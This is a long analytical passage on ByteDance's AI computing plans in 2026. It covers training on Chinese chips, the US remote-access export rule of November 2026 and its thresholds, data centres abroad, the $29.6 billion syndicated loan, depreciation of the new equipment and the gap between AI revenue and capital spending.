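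Inference is easier to move to a different kind of chip than training is. A company can shift one model or one kind of request at a time, and if a server fails, another can take over. In training, a fault in one chip can interrupt the whole run, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks and spoil the model.

### Seed-OSS and training on domestic chips

The best evidence that ByteDance can train on Chinese chips is the company's own statement. Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training for ByteDance's large models, said in a speech on 5 December 2026 that the company had completed pre-training its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026) printed the speech. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Post-training then improves its answers and teaches it particular skills.

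In August 2025, ByteDance released Seed-OSS, a set of 36-billion-parameter models pre-trained on 12 trillion tokens. Pre-training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Ten thousand chips with a third of the H200's speed, working at 30% of their maximum, would need about a month to perform them.

That is a serious training run, and it shows that ByteDance's engineers had working training software for at least one Chinese accelerator by the summer of 2025. Zhu did not name the chip or its maker, or say how many chips were used, how much time was lost to faults or how the cost compared with Nvidia hardware. Those details would show whether using domestic chips was a sensible choice.

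Seed-OSS was also far smaller than the models ByteDance now wants to build. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes plans for a model with about 140 times as many parameters. The difference in computing is smaller than this ratio, because Seed-OSS uses all its parameters for every token, while a very large model normally uses only a small fraction of its own.

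A better comparison uses Zhu's estimate that the leading US laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens. A model that used 200 billion parameters for each of those tokens would need 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about 90 times as many as Seed-OSS needed. To finish in 100 days, ByteDance would need roughly 185,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs running at 30% of their maximum speed, or 70,000 H200s at 40%. The number of Ascends is larger than DeepSeek's entire order, and all the chips would have to work together reliably. Seed-OSS provides no evidence about a run of that size.

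Zhu said cautiously that domestic chips "may" provide key support for large-scale training in future, and that the experience from Seed-OSS would help with larger runs on the next generation. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* adds that Seed's managers admit the team is still well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhu attributed the gap to the US companies' head start, research experience and resources, so better chips alone would not close it.

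Other Chinese models provide stronger evidence that domestic chips can handle inference than that they can handle training. DeepSeek has released production code for running its models on Ascend chips, and MiniMax has adapted M4 to the Ascend 950DT and to an accelerator from Alibaba's T-Head. A company can do this kind of work after training its model on Nvidia hardware. CITIC Securities expects domestic chips to meet the training and inference needs of more large models in 2027, but that depends on the supply of chips as well as their quality.

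### The 2027 budgets

The American restrictions of November 2026 made that supply more urgent. Reuters reported on 2 December, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, citing four people familiar with the matter. Two of them said ByteDance plans to spend more on its own AI chips and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

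Figures are available only for Tencent's possible shift. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware elsewhere. If it lost access to Nvidia altogether, most of the money would go to domestic suppliers. Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head's chips.

All three companies would compete for limited production. State-owned telecom carriers are buying too. China Mobile began a purchase of 52,160 accelerator cards on 20 November, about 2.5 times its previous order, according to 第一财经. ByteDance's own chip faces the same competition because it still needs a foundry, memory and substrates.

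ByteDance had still not decided how much of its 2027 budget to move to Chinese chips, and the sources warned that domestic factories could not keep up with demand. ByteDance may therefore assign more money to Chinese chips than it can spend in 2027.

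## Data centres abroad and the US rule on remote access

For most of 2026, ByteDance could use Nvidia's best chips as long as the chips stayed outside China and another company owned them. US export rules apply when someone ships a chip or transfers it to a new user. A customer who uses a chip in Malaysia remotely moves only data, so until November much of the industry treated such rentals as legal without a licence.

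By contrast, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply the same advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer's data centre is in another country. *Enforcement pause has limits*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that BIS restated this requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), the guidance cleared up an ambiguity left by the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the requirement covers servers as well as bare chips.

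A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore faced the same restriction as one in Beijing. A Malaysian-owned cloud company could buy the servers and rent them to either subsidiary.

For training, renting chips in a foreign data centre is nearly as useful as owning them. Engineers send their data and code to the data centre, run the job remotely and copy back the finished parameters, which take up only about 200 gigabytes for a 200-billion-parameter model. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for the parameters of some advanced models, but the US government never enforced it.

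Data centres abroad are less suitable for serving Doubao's users in China, because sending their questions overseas adds delay and moves personal data across the border, which Chinese law restricts.

### Projects in Asia, Europe and Brazil

ByteDance's largest known rental is in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, on a plan to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems there, containing 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion.

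If Aolani installed all of those chips, they would give Seed the arithmetic speed of about 82,000 H200s, roughly eight times as many as ByteDance had received in mainland China by August. At 40% of its maximum speed, the Malaysian cluster could finish a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in about three months. That is the earlier estimate for training a model on the scale of those from the leading US laboratories.

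Most of ByteDance's other foreign projects are TikTok's. The table combines the Thai and Finnish projects that The Decoder mentioned in May with earlier announcements by companies and governments.

| Country | Project | Partner | Reported size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Blackwell cluster | Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200 chips, over $2.5 billion | planned in March 2026 |
| Malaysia | AI hub and larger data centre in Johor | – | 11.5 billion ringgit (about $2.4 billion) | announced by the trade minister in June 2024 |
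| Thailand | TikTok data hosting | – | $25 billion | planned |
| Brazil | TikTok data centre in Ceará | Omnia and Casa dos Ventos | over 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) | announced in December 2025 |
| Finland | TikTok data centre | – | $1.2 billion | planned |
| Norway | TikTok data centre in Hamar | Green Mountain | up to 150 MW | in use |

These amounts aren't comparable with one another or with a yearly capital budget, because some cover many years and the Brazilian total probably includes the partners' investment.

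The $25 billion planned for Thailand is too much for buildings alone, so it must include a lot of equipment. At an assumed $10 million per megawatt before any servers, it would pay for 2,500 MW of data centres. Even before November, ByteDance could not install restricted accelerators in its own buildings there unless the supplier had a licence. Either the project relies on ordinary servers, storage and weaker chips, or another company was to own the accelerators.

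By contrast, TikTok is building the European sites to keep European users' data in Europe, under pressure from regulators. Storing videos and personal data takes few accelerators.

### Renting and owning in the accounts

The Malaysian cluster shows how much a capex figure can depend on whether ByteDance buys or rents. In a hypothetical comparison, ByteDance could either buy the cluster for $2.5 billion and use it for five years, or rent it for three years at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, which is about $950 million a year. The 8% interest rate used below is also an assumption.

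| | Purchase | Lease of the whole cluster | Computing bought as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex in the first year | $2.5 billion | usually none | none |
| Average yearly cost in the profit figure | $0.5 billion | $0.95 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Debt added at the start | none, if paid in cash | about $2.4 billion | none |

A contract for 500 specific systems that only ByteDance can use would probably count as a lease, so ByteDance would record the future rent as a debt even though its capex stayed at zero. If Aolani could move ByteDance's work among machines as it liked, ByteDance would be buying a service instead.

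Renting also divides the risk differently. A buyer that loses the right to use its chips still bears their cost. If ByteDance loses the right to use a rented cluster, the operator has to find another customer, and ByteDance's loss depends on how much it paid in advance and on the contract's terms for a change in the law. This became a practical question in November.

### What the rule requires

On 16 November 2026, BIS put on public display an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the government has considered public comments. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

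Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export an advanced accelerator, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.

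Whoever supplies or transfers the chips is responsible for the licence; ByteDance, as the tenant, ships nothing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the rule as treating remote access as an export, which describes its effect but not how it works legally. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who the tenant is.

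Two provisions make the requirement harder to avoid. An operator that imports chips for a permitted customer and later gives ByteDance access above the threshold may need a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content doesn't apply, so putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement.

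*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, which would leave the Malaysian cluster outside the new control. Morrison Foerster reads the control as applying worldwide, depending on where the customer has its headquarters. This reading is much more plausible, because it fits the purpose BIS gives for the control and because chips for data centres in China already needed a licence.

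The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the rule's reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this country requirement if they file monthly reports, but a US-owned data centre in Malaysia presumably still needs a licence to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

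ByteDance has large projects in three of the five countries. A local partner in Johor or Ceará now needs a licence for advanced chips even if it promises never to rent them to a Chinese company. Finland and Norway are not on the list, but the worldwide control still applies to chips there that serve ByteDance.

### When it took effect

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the date BIS gives for its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Stan had correctly reported on 16 November that the rule would take effect on publication. Some news reports gave other dates. Inquisitr, for example, reported in *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) that the rule would take effect in 90 days, but that period is for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies.

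| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS puts the text on public display |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule appears in the Federal Register and takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres need a licence to continue serving Chinese companies above the threshold |

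According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that continues without a licence after the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That matters more to an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips than to one with a full building and no plans to expand. The firm also describes the claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals as significant but contestable, so the lawfulness of past arrangements may also be disputed.

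### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the chip score explained earlier, added up over all the chips that the data centre makes available to such customers. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers.

Newer chips reach the limit sooner.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
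|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 |

The planned Malaysian cluster would have a total of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the threshold, so Aolani could give ByteDance access to fewer than 1% of the cluster's chips without a licence. In 2024, ByteDance engineers described MegaScale, a training system they had tested on a cluster of 12,288 older GPUs. Even that cluster would have a total about five times the threshold if its chips were A100s.

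The threshold leaves room for experiments and training small models but rules out training anything close to the best US systems. A cluster just below it, running at 40% of its maximum speed, could repeat the pre-training of ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS model in about 100 days. The earlier example, a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, would take two and a half years.

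A data centre just below the threshold could handle very little of ByteDance's inference. At the throughput DeepSeek published, its 757 chips could process about 265 billion tokens a day, or 0.15% of the daily volume ByteDance reported for June. ByteDance would need more than 670 such data centres to serve the full volume.

Those sites would also have to count as separate under the rule, which counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a single system. Large inference services normally link their sites this way so that they can send requests from a busy site to an idle one. ByteDance could run small, unconnected sites in different countries, but each would need spare chips for its own busiest hour.

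Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together, so BIS will probably receive objections to these provisions. BIS could change them in a final rule, but they apply in the meantime.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

Stan reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. ByteDance has more to gain from this than most companies, because TikTok's recommendation system chooses videos for a huge audience outside China and needs accelerators close to those users. Without the exemption, the rule could have disrupted TikTok, which earns much of ByteDance's foreign advertising revenue.

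The exemption fits the rule's main target. According to the text Johnson quotes, the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI. A system that predicts whether someone will watch a video is very different from such a model.

The distinction is difficult in practice because the same accelerator can do both jobs. TikTok's traffic in any region falls at night, and an efficient company would use the idle chips for training or for generating video. If those chips exceed the threshold, switching them could turn an exempt use into one that needs a licence. ByteDance may have to keep separate clusters abroad and leave part of the exempt cluster idle for some of the day.

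The line between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear. A modern recommendation system may use a large model to interpret a video before deciding who sees it. ByteDance could argue that this model is part of the recommender, and a US official could reply that the company might also use it in a chatbot. A data centre operator would find it hard to tell from its servers which use was involved, because electricity use and network traffic show only roughly what a customer is computing.

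| Use of rented chips abroad | Position under the rule | ByteDance's main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok recommendations | exempt | none needed |
| Training Seed's large models | exposed | H200s and domestic chips in China |
| AI assistants and video tools for foreign users | exposed above the threshold | small separate sites, or chips in China |
| Cloud sales to foreign companies | exposed above the threshold | the same |

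Training is the most exposed because it needs thousands of chips in one place. The alternatives in China are also poor, since Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 and domestic chips are weaker and in short supply.

Cloud sales are exposed to the rule even when the final customer isn't Chinese. If an Indonesian film studio uses Seedance through ByteDance's cloud, ByteDance is still the company renting the chips. Based on the revenue and margin figures given earlier, serving Seedance's foreign customers would cost about 150 million yuan a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 15,000 chips, roughly 20 times the threshold for H200s. ByteDance may already serve some of these customers from China, where the rule makes no difference, but that would use chips it needs for Doubao.

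Doubao is less exposed because most of its users are in China, but the indirect effect could still be large. If Seed has to train its models in China, it will compete with Doubao for the same accelerators and data-centre space.

### Cancelled orders and unwanted chips

Chinese companies had expected the restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November, based on three unnamed people. According to that story, one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure overseas capacity, and some companies had approached operators about reserving it. Their immediate fear was that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive could build support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress. The rule came four days after the story, so few of them can have gained much time.

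Suppliers then went further than the rule requires. In *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, Stan (2026) relays a CNBC report of 26 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI computing, that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity was for Chinese customers. Nvidia's own policy had been to refuse customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

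If sellers keep to this condition, the 12 million threshold will matter much less than it seems, because an operator could lawfully rent 700 H200s to ByteDance and still lose its supplier. The condition makes commercial sense for sellers, since one small Chinese tenant is worth little compared with the risk of an investigation.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks had put loans for related projects on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

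AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's total of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. This total covers the whole market, and AIAIAI.FYI gives no separate figure for ByteDance. It is about 84 billion yuan, almost the same as ByteDance's processor budget in the December 2025 plan. Some of the delayed business may still go ahead, since contracts waiting for a licence could resume in 2027. Operators that have sold their chips can't easily return to the business.

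Prices suggest that the disruption was real but limited. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s had gone up for sale, many meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and that B300 rents had fallen about 7% in a month. Asian operators were looking for US customers instead. If Chinese companies had accounted for most of the demand, rents would probably have fallen much further. Other customers seem willing to take much of the capacity, so operators are less likely to wait for ByteDance to get permission.

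No account of these effects names a ByteDance contract that an operator has cancelled. But the size of the company's plans and the changes to its 2027 chip budget clearly show that it is exposed.

### Can Washington enforce it?

BIS has no authority to inspect a Malaysian data centre at will, so it relies on the operator's need for more chips and the suppliers' fear of penalties. The response of sellers and banks in the first two weeks suggests that this pressure works well on companies that have a reputation to protect and want to stay in the business.

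It works less well on a company set up for a single deal. The rule expects suppliers to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, but ByteDance's name need not appear if one intermediary rents from another. Such an arrangement would be a serious legal risk for ByteDance because it has many foreign interests, while smaller Chinese laboratories have less to lose. There is no evidence that ByteDance has tried it.

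Smuggling is the older enforcement problem. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be over a million chips at the power draw of an H200 server. Part of their evidence is that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records servers by where they were made and Taiwan records them by where it ships them, so the servers must pass through other countries.

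That alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues use price to distinguish the two. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is normal for an AI server and far too high for most others. This is persuasive evidence that they were AI servers, but it doesn't show exactly how many restricted chips they contained, and trade statistics don't identify the final buyers.

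If the estimate is roughly right, the rental rule could increase smuggling, because Chinese companies that lose legal access abroad will pay more for chips at home. The licence requirement for the five countries is partly a response to that risk. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, mentioned both smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote access when explaining the rule to CNBC. The US government could also punish countries that tolerate evasion, possibly by restricting imports.

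The way the government wrote the rule may also cause problems. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff now have to interpret definitions they did not choose, process the licence applications and answer legal challenges.

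Export controls also leave a gap that can't easily be closed. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the US and use it from abroad. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas never leaves the country, so no export takes place. ByteDance's ownership of TikTok caused years of conflict with Washington, so a large ByteDance training cluster in the US would be politically difficult and easy for Congress to forbid. Other Chinese companies might find this approach more practical.

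### Slower models or faster domestic chips

There is a strong case that the rule will slow Chinese developers in 2027. ByteDance has no source of computing power in China comparable to the planned Malaysian cluster, and Chinese chip makers could not meet demand even before the rule. If training has to move to weaker and scarcer chips, Seed will run fewer experiments and take longer to train each large model.

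According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adjust partially by training at home and running inference abroad. Inference can run in small separate clusters, which can stay under the rule's threshold. But Chinese-made accelerators are better suited to inference than to large training runs, so this arrangement would use them for the work they do less well. The sellers' refusal to accept any Chinese tenants could close even the small foreign sites. The plan would work best for companies that already have enough Nvidia chips in China for training.

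Export controls bring Huawei and Cambricon orders from customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia, and critics of the controls usually argue that this helps the two companies. But Chinese chip makers already had more orders than they could fill in 2026. An extra 10 billion yuan from ByteDance can't quickly produce more chips if the factories are full.

The rule could help domestic suppliers more through software. When ByteDance could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, its best engineers had little reason to spend months making large training runs work on Ascend. Now they have one, and other users of the chip would benefit from the faults they find and the tools they write. Secure demand would also make it easier for Chinese companies to finance new factories and memory plants. Those take years to build, so the rule will probably slow progress for the next year or two and strengthen the Chinese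 chip industry after that.

The size of the slowdown depends partly on licences. By May, BIS had approved a licence for ByteDance's H200s in China. It covered about 100 times as many chips as the company may now rent in a foreign data centre without a licence. The US government could also license some foreign rentals, especially since a chip in Malaysia is easier to cut off than one in Beijing. China has threatened countermeasures, which could make such approvals part of a wider trade negotiation.

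## How ByteDance pays for the spending

People familiar with ByteDance's plans told Bloomberg in May that the company would fund much of its 2026 capital spending from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. The original budget of 160 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) was less than half of that profit, but the spending under discussion by May was up to $70 billion, which exceeded it. Later reports put the profit lower.

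### Three figures for 2025 profit

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance had made about $40 billion of net income in the first three quarters and was on track for $50 billion for the year. The Information's sources later gave a lower figure. According to *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, 董's Chinese summary of their account, 2025 profit rose 27% to $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion.

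The two news organisations probably used different measures of profit. The Information's figures for 2026 imply that ByteDance earned $20–22 billion in the first half of 2025. To reach $40 billion after nine months, it would have had to earn almost as much again in the third quarter. Bloomberg's sources may have left out some costs, such as shares and options for employees.

The lowest profit figure follows International Financial Reporting Standards. The Vietnamese website index.vn cites a South China Morning Post estimate that profit fell from $33 billion in 2024 to about $10 billion in 2025. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) presents the fall of more than 70% as a company disclosure, while Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* attributes the information to a person familiar with the matter. Li Liang explained the figure in a public reply and didn't dispute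 it, so it is probably right.

Yang's source attributed the $23 billion fall in profit to heavy spending on AI chips, model development and computing in the second half of the year. Chip purchases can't explain much of it. If ByteDance bought 150 billion yuan of equipment evenly over 2025 and wrote it off over five years, the 2025 charge would be only about 15 billion yuan, or $2 billion. Li's explanation, changes in the cost of preferred shares and options, fits the numbers better. The Information's growth rate also implies a 2024 profit of $33 billion, so the two accounts agree on 2024 but differ by $32 billion for 2025.

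The preferred-share charge takes no cash, so the $42 billion is a better guide than the $10 billion to what ByteDance could spend on servers. Options, however, cost cash if the company buys the resulting shares back from its staff.

| Period | Net profit | Revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $33 billion | about $155 billion (implied) | index.vn for profit, 董 for revenue growth |
| 2025, forecast in December | about $50 billion | – | Bloomberg |
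| 2025, reported in September 2026 | $42 billion | about $200 billion | The Information, relayed by 董 |
| 2025, under international standards | about $10 billion | – | South China Morning Post, relayed by index.vn |
| First half of 2026 | $20 billion | about $120 billion | The Information, relayed by 董 |

### Profit in the first half of 2026

TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) credits TikTok's advertising and e-commerce outside China with much of the 30% revenue growth that The Information reported for the first half of 2026.

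凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) gives ByteDance's net profit margin as 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026. The margin for 2025 was still 21% on The Information's figures, but the half-year numbers imply that it fell from 22–24% in the first half to 19–20% in the second. The Standard also reported a lower operating margin in the second half, which it attributed to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce business and rising investment.

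If profit had kept pace with revenue, ByteDance would have earned $26–29 billion in the first half of 2026, so higher costs reduced profit by $6–9 billion. Depreciation on new equipment probably explains only about $2.5 billion of that, assuming purchases of 160 to 200 billion yuan a year and a five-year life. Most of the rest must be costs that reduce profit immediately, such as rented computing, electricity and salaries. Some of those costs are unrelated to AI, such as TikTok's spending to expand its online shop in the US.

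The sale of part of TikTok's US business in January makes the comparison with 2025 less certain. 董 writes that ByteDance sold 80% of its US data security unit to an American-controlled joint venture and kept the company that collects the app's revenue. The deal should therefore have had little effect on sales. It could have produced a one-off gain or loss, but The Information's account, as relayed in Chinese, doesn't mention one. If the $20 billion includes a gain, profit from the ordinary business fell by more than the single-digit percentage The Information's sources gave.

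### The $29.6 billion loan

In June ByteDance approached banks for $20 billion, its largest loan yet from outside mainland China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026). By 3 September the loan had grown to $29.6 billion. Banks had offered more than $30 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (2026).

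ByteDance's $30 billion loan is syndicated, meaning that a group of banks lends under a single contract, because few banks want to risk that much on one customer. One or two banks, here Citigroup and JPMorgan, coordinate the deal and invite others to join on the agreed terms. Each bank offers an amount, and the coordinators decide how much each one lends.

ByteDance would have three years to repay, with an option to extend to five. The interest rate is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a US benchmark that tracks the cost of overnight borrowing, plus a margin of 0.68 percentage points. The margin costs about $200 million a year, $50 million less than it would at the 0.85 points ByteDance paid on its previous offshore loan. If SOFR averaged 4%, total interest would be about $1.4 billion a year, or 3% of the $42 billion profit.

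The margin is low because banks are confident in ByteDance and have few other large borrowers to choose from. 华尔街见闻, also summarising Bloomberg, reports that Asia's loan market had its weakest first half in 16 years, and that the only dollar loan in the region larger than ByteDance's in 2026 was a $40 billion bridge loan to SoftBank.

On 4 September the banks were still confirming their shares of the loan and nobody had signed it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 凤凰网 and 董 both wrote as if ByteDance had the money, but neither gave a signing date.

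The stated purpose is "general corporate purposes", which lets ByteDance use the money for almost anything. Dina takes this to mean data centres, and the timing supports this. But ByteDance could use part of the money to repay the $10.8 billion it borrowed from about 20 banks in 2024, in which case only $18.8 billion would be new money.

### Why a profitable company borrows

ByteDance has to pay for servers on or before delivery, but the income from them comes in over several years. Without a loan, a year of unusually heavy spending would use up the cash it keeps for emergencies and acquisitions. Doubling the first-half profit gives $40 billion for the year, $30 billion less than the $70 billion of capex. The loan is almost exactly the size of that gap, though this may be a coincidence, since ByteDance first asked for only $20 billion.

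ByteDance probably also borrows because it needs dollars to buy Nvidia's chips and build data centres in Thailand or Brazil. Most of its revenue still comes from China, where the government limits how freely companies can convert yuan and send money abroad. An offshore dollar loan lets ByteDance pay for the chips and data centres without waiting for permission to move its Chinese profits.

The main alternative to the loan would be selling shares. CapLight, which tracks trades in private companies' shares, values ByteDance at $630 billion, according to 董. Raising $29.6 billion by selling shares would mean giving new investors nearly 5% of the company permanently, whereas the loan costs perhaps $1.4 billion a year and ends after five years at most. A company with weak profits may not have this choice, because banks would charge it far more or refuse to lend.

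The debt looks manageable, since it equals about nine months of profit at the first-half rate. Its short term is a bigger weakness than its size, because ByteDance would have to repay or refinance the loan by about 2031 even if the data centres it funded needed ten years to earn back their cost.

### From capital spending to yearly cost

ByteDance doesn't publish the figures it uses for depreciation, so all the inputs in the following example are assumptions. Servers and other equipment make up seven eighths of the capital spending, close to the share estimated earlier for a complete AI site, and buildings make up the rest. Equipment lasts four to six years and buildings last 30.

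For 160 billion yuan, with equipment lasting five years, the yearly charge is

140 ÷ 5 + 20 ÷ 30 = 28.7 billion yuan.

The table converts the yuan amounts at the September rate of 6.71 to the dollar.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly charge on 160 billion yuan | Yearly charge on $70 billion | $70 billion charge as a share of $42 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 35.7 billion yuan ($5.3 billion) | $15.6 billion | 37% |
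| 5 years | 28.7 billion yuan ($4.3 billion) | $12.5 billion | 30% |
| 6 years | 24.0 billion yuan ($3.6 billion) | $10.5 billion | 25% |

Depreciation also reduces taxable profit, so net profit would fall by less than these amounts.

Depreciating equipment over six years instead of four would raise ByteDance's yearly pre-tax profit by about $5 billion on $70 billion of spending, without changing its cash. Export controls give ByteDance an unusual reason to assume a long life, because a company that can't buy better chips keeps using its old ones. If much better chips did become available, ByteDance might have to retire equipment early and deduct the remaining cost from profit at once.

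Each year's servers add a depreciation charge to those from earlier purchases. The next table is based on three assumptions: ByteDance spends the same amount every year, purchases arrive evenly through the year, and equipment lasts five years.

| Year | Charge if it spends 160 billion yuan a year | Charge if it spends $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 billion yuan | $6 billion |
| 2 | 43 billion yuan | $19 billion |
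| 3 | 72 billion yuan | $31 billion |
| 4 | 100 billion yuan | $44 billion |
| 5 | 129 billion yuan | $56 billion |
| 6 | 144 billion yuan | $63 billion |

In the first year, $70 billion of spending would reduce profit by only about $6 billion through depreciation. By the fourth year, the depreciation charge would exceed ByteDance's 2025 profit, as reported by The Information. Some of it would replace charges on older servers that had ended by then, but ByteDance would still need far more income to keep its profit from shrinking. Its 2026 profit therefore can't be used to judge whether it can afford the spending.

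### The gap between AI income and spending

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, argues that Chinese companies earn far too little from AI for what they are spending. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that revenue from AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's capital expenditure. The percentage seems to come from dividing the $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue from all Chinese AI models by Rhodium's $139 billion total for capital expenditure, which gives 7.7%.

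Older businesses such as advertising and e-commerce have to fill the gap, but at some companies they no longer bring in enough cash. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the cash left after capital spending, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments in the second quarter, nearly as much as its capex of 59 billion. If ByteDance also pays suppliers early to secure scarce chips, it needs more cash in a given year than its capex figure suggests.

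US technology companies have covered similar shortfalls mainly with long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies depend more on bank loans and new shares, which makes their plans sensitive to the stock market. Alibaba was trying to raise about $10 billion by issuing shares in September, according to 凤凰网. Stan notes that the STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology companies, fell 43% between late July and about 20 November. The credit-rating company Moody's finds that Chinese cloud companies have less financial flexibility than their US rivals and rely more on debt, according to Caixin (2026).

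Logan Wright, who wrote the Rhodium report with Endeavour Tian, told The New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than the shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder has said the company can't afford to train the largest models, so money is already a limit for some laboratories.

The 8% figure exaggerates the problem in some ways. It compares one year's income with spending on equipment that will earn money for several years. It also seems to leave out most income from renting AI computing to customers, although the companies buy many of their chips for that purpose. Alibaba's AI-related cloud products alone were earning about 72 billion yuan a year by the September quarter, about the same as Rhodium's figure for all Chinese models combined. But the 8% figure also understates the problem by counting revenue, because AI labs have to pay for staff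 and electricity before they can spend what is left on servers.

### How far this applies to ByteDance

ByteDance isn't among the 13 companies in Rhodium's survey. Rhodium describes the 13 as publicly listed, although one of them, Huawei, is not. Rhodium's capex total probably still includes ByteDance, because Rhodium calls the company's raised budget the largest single contributor to this year's growth in spending. The revenue figure probably includes ByteDance too, since Stan describes it as covering all of China's AI models.

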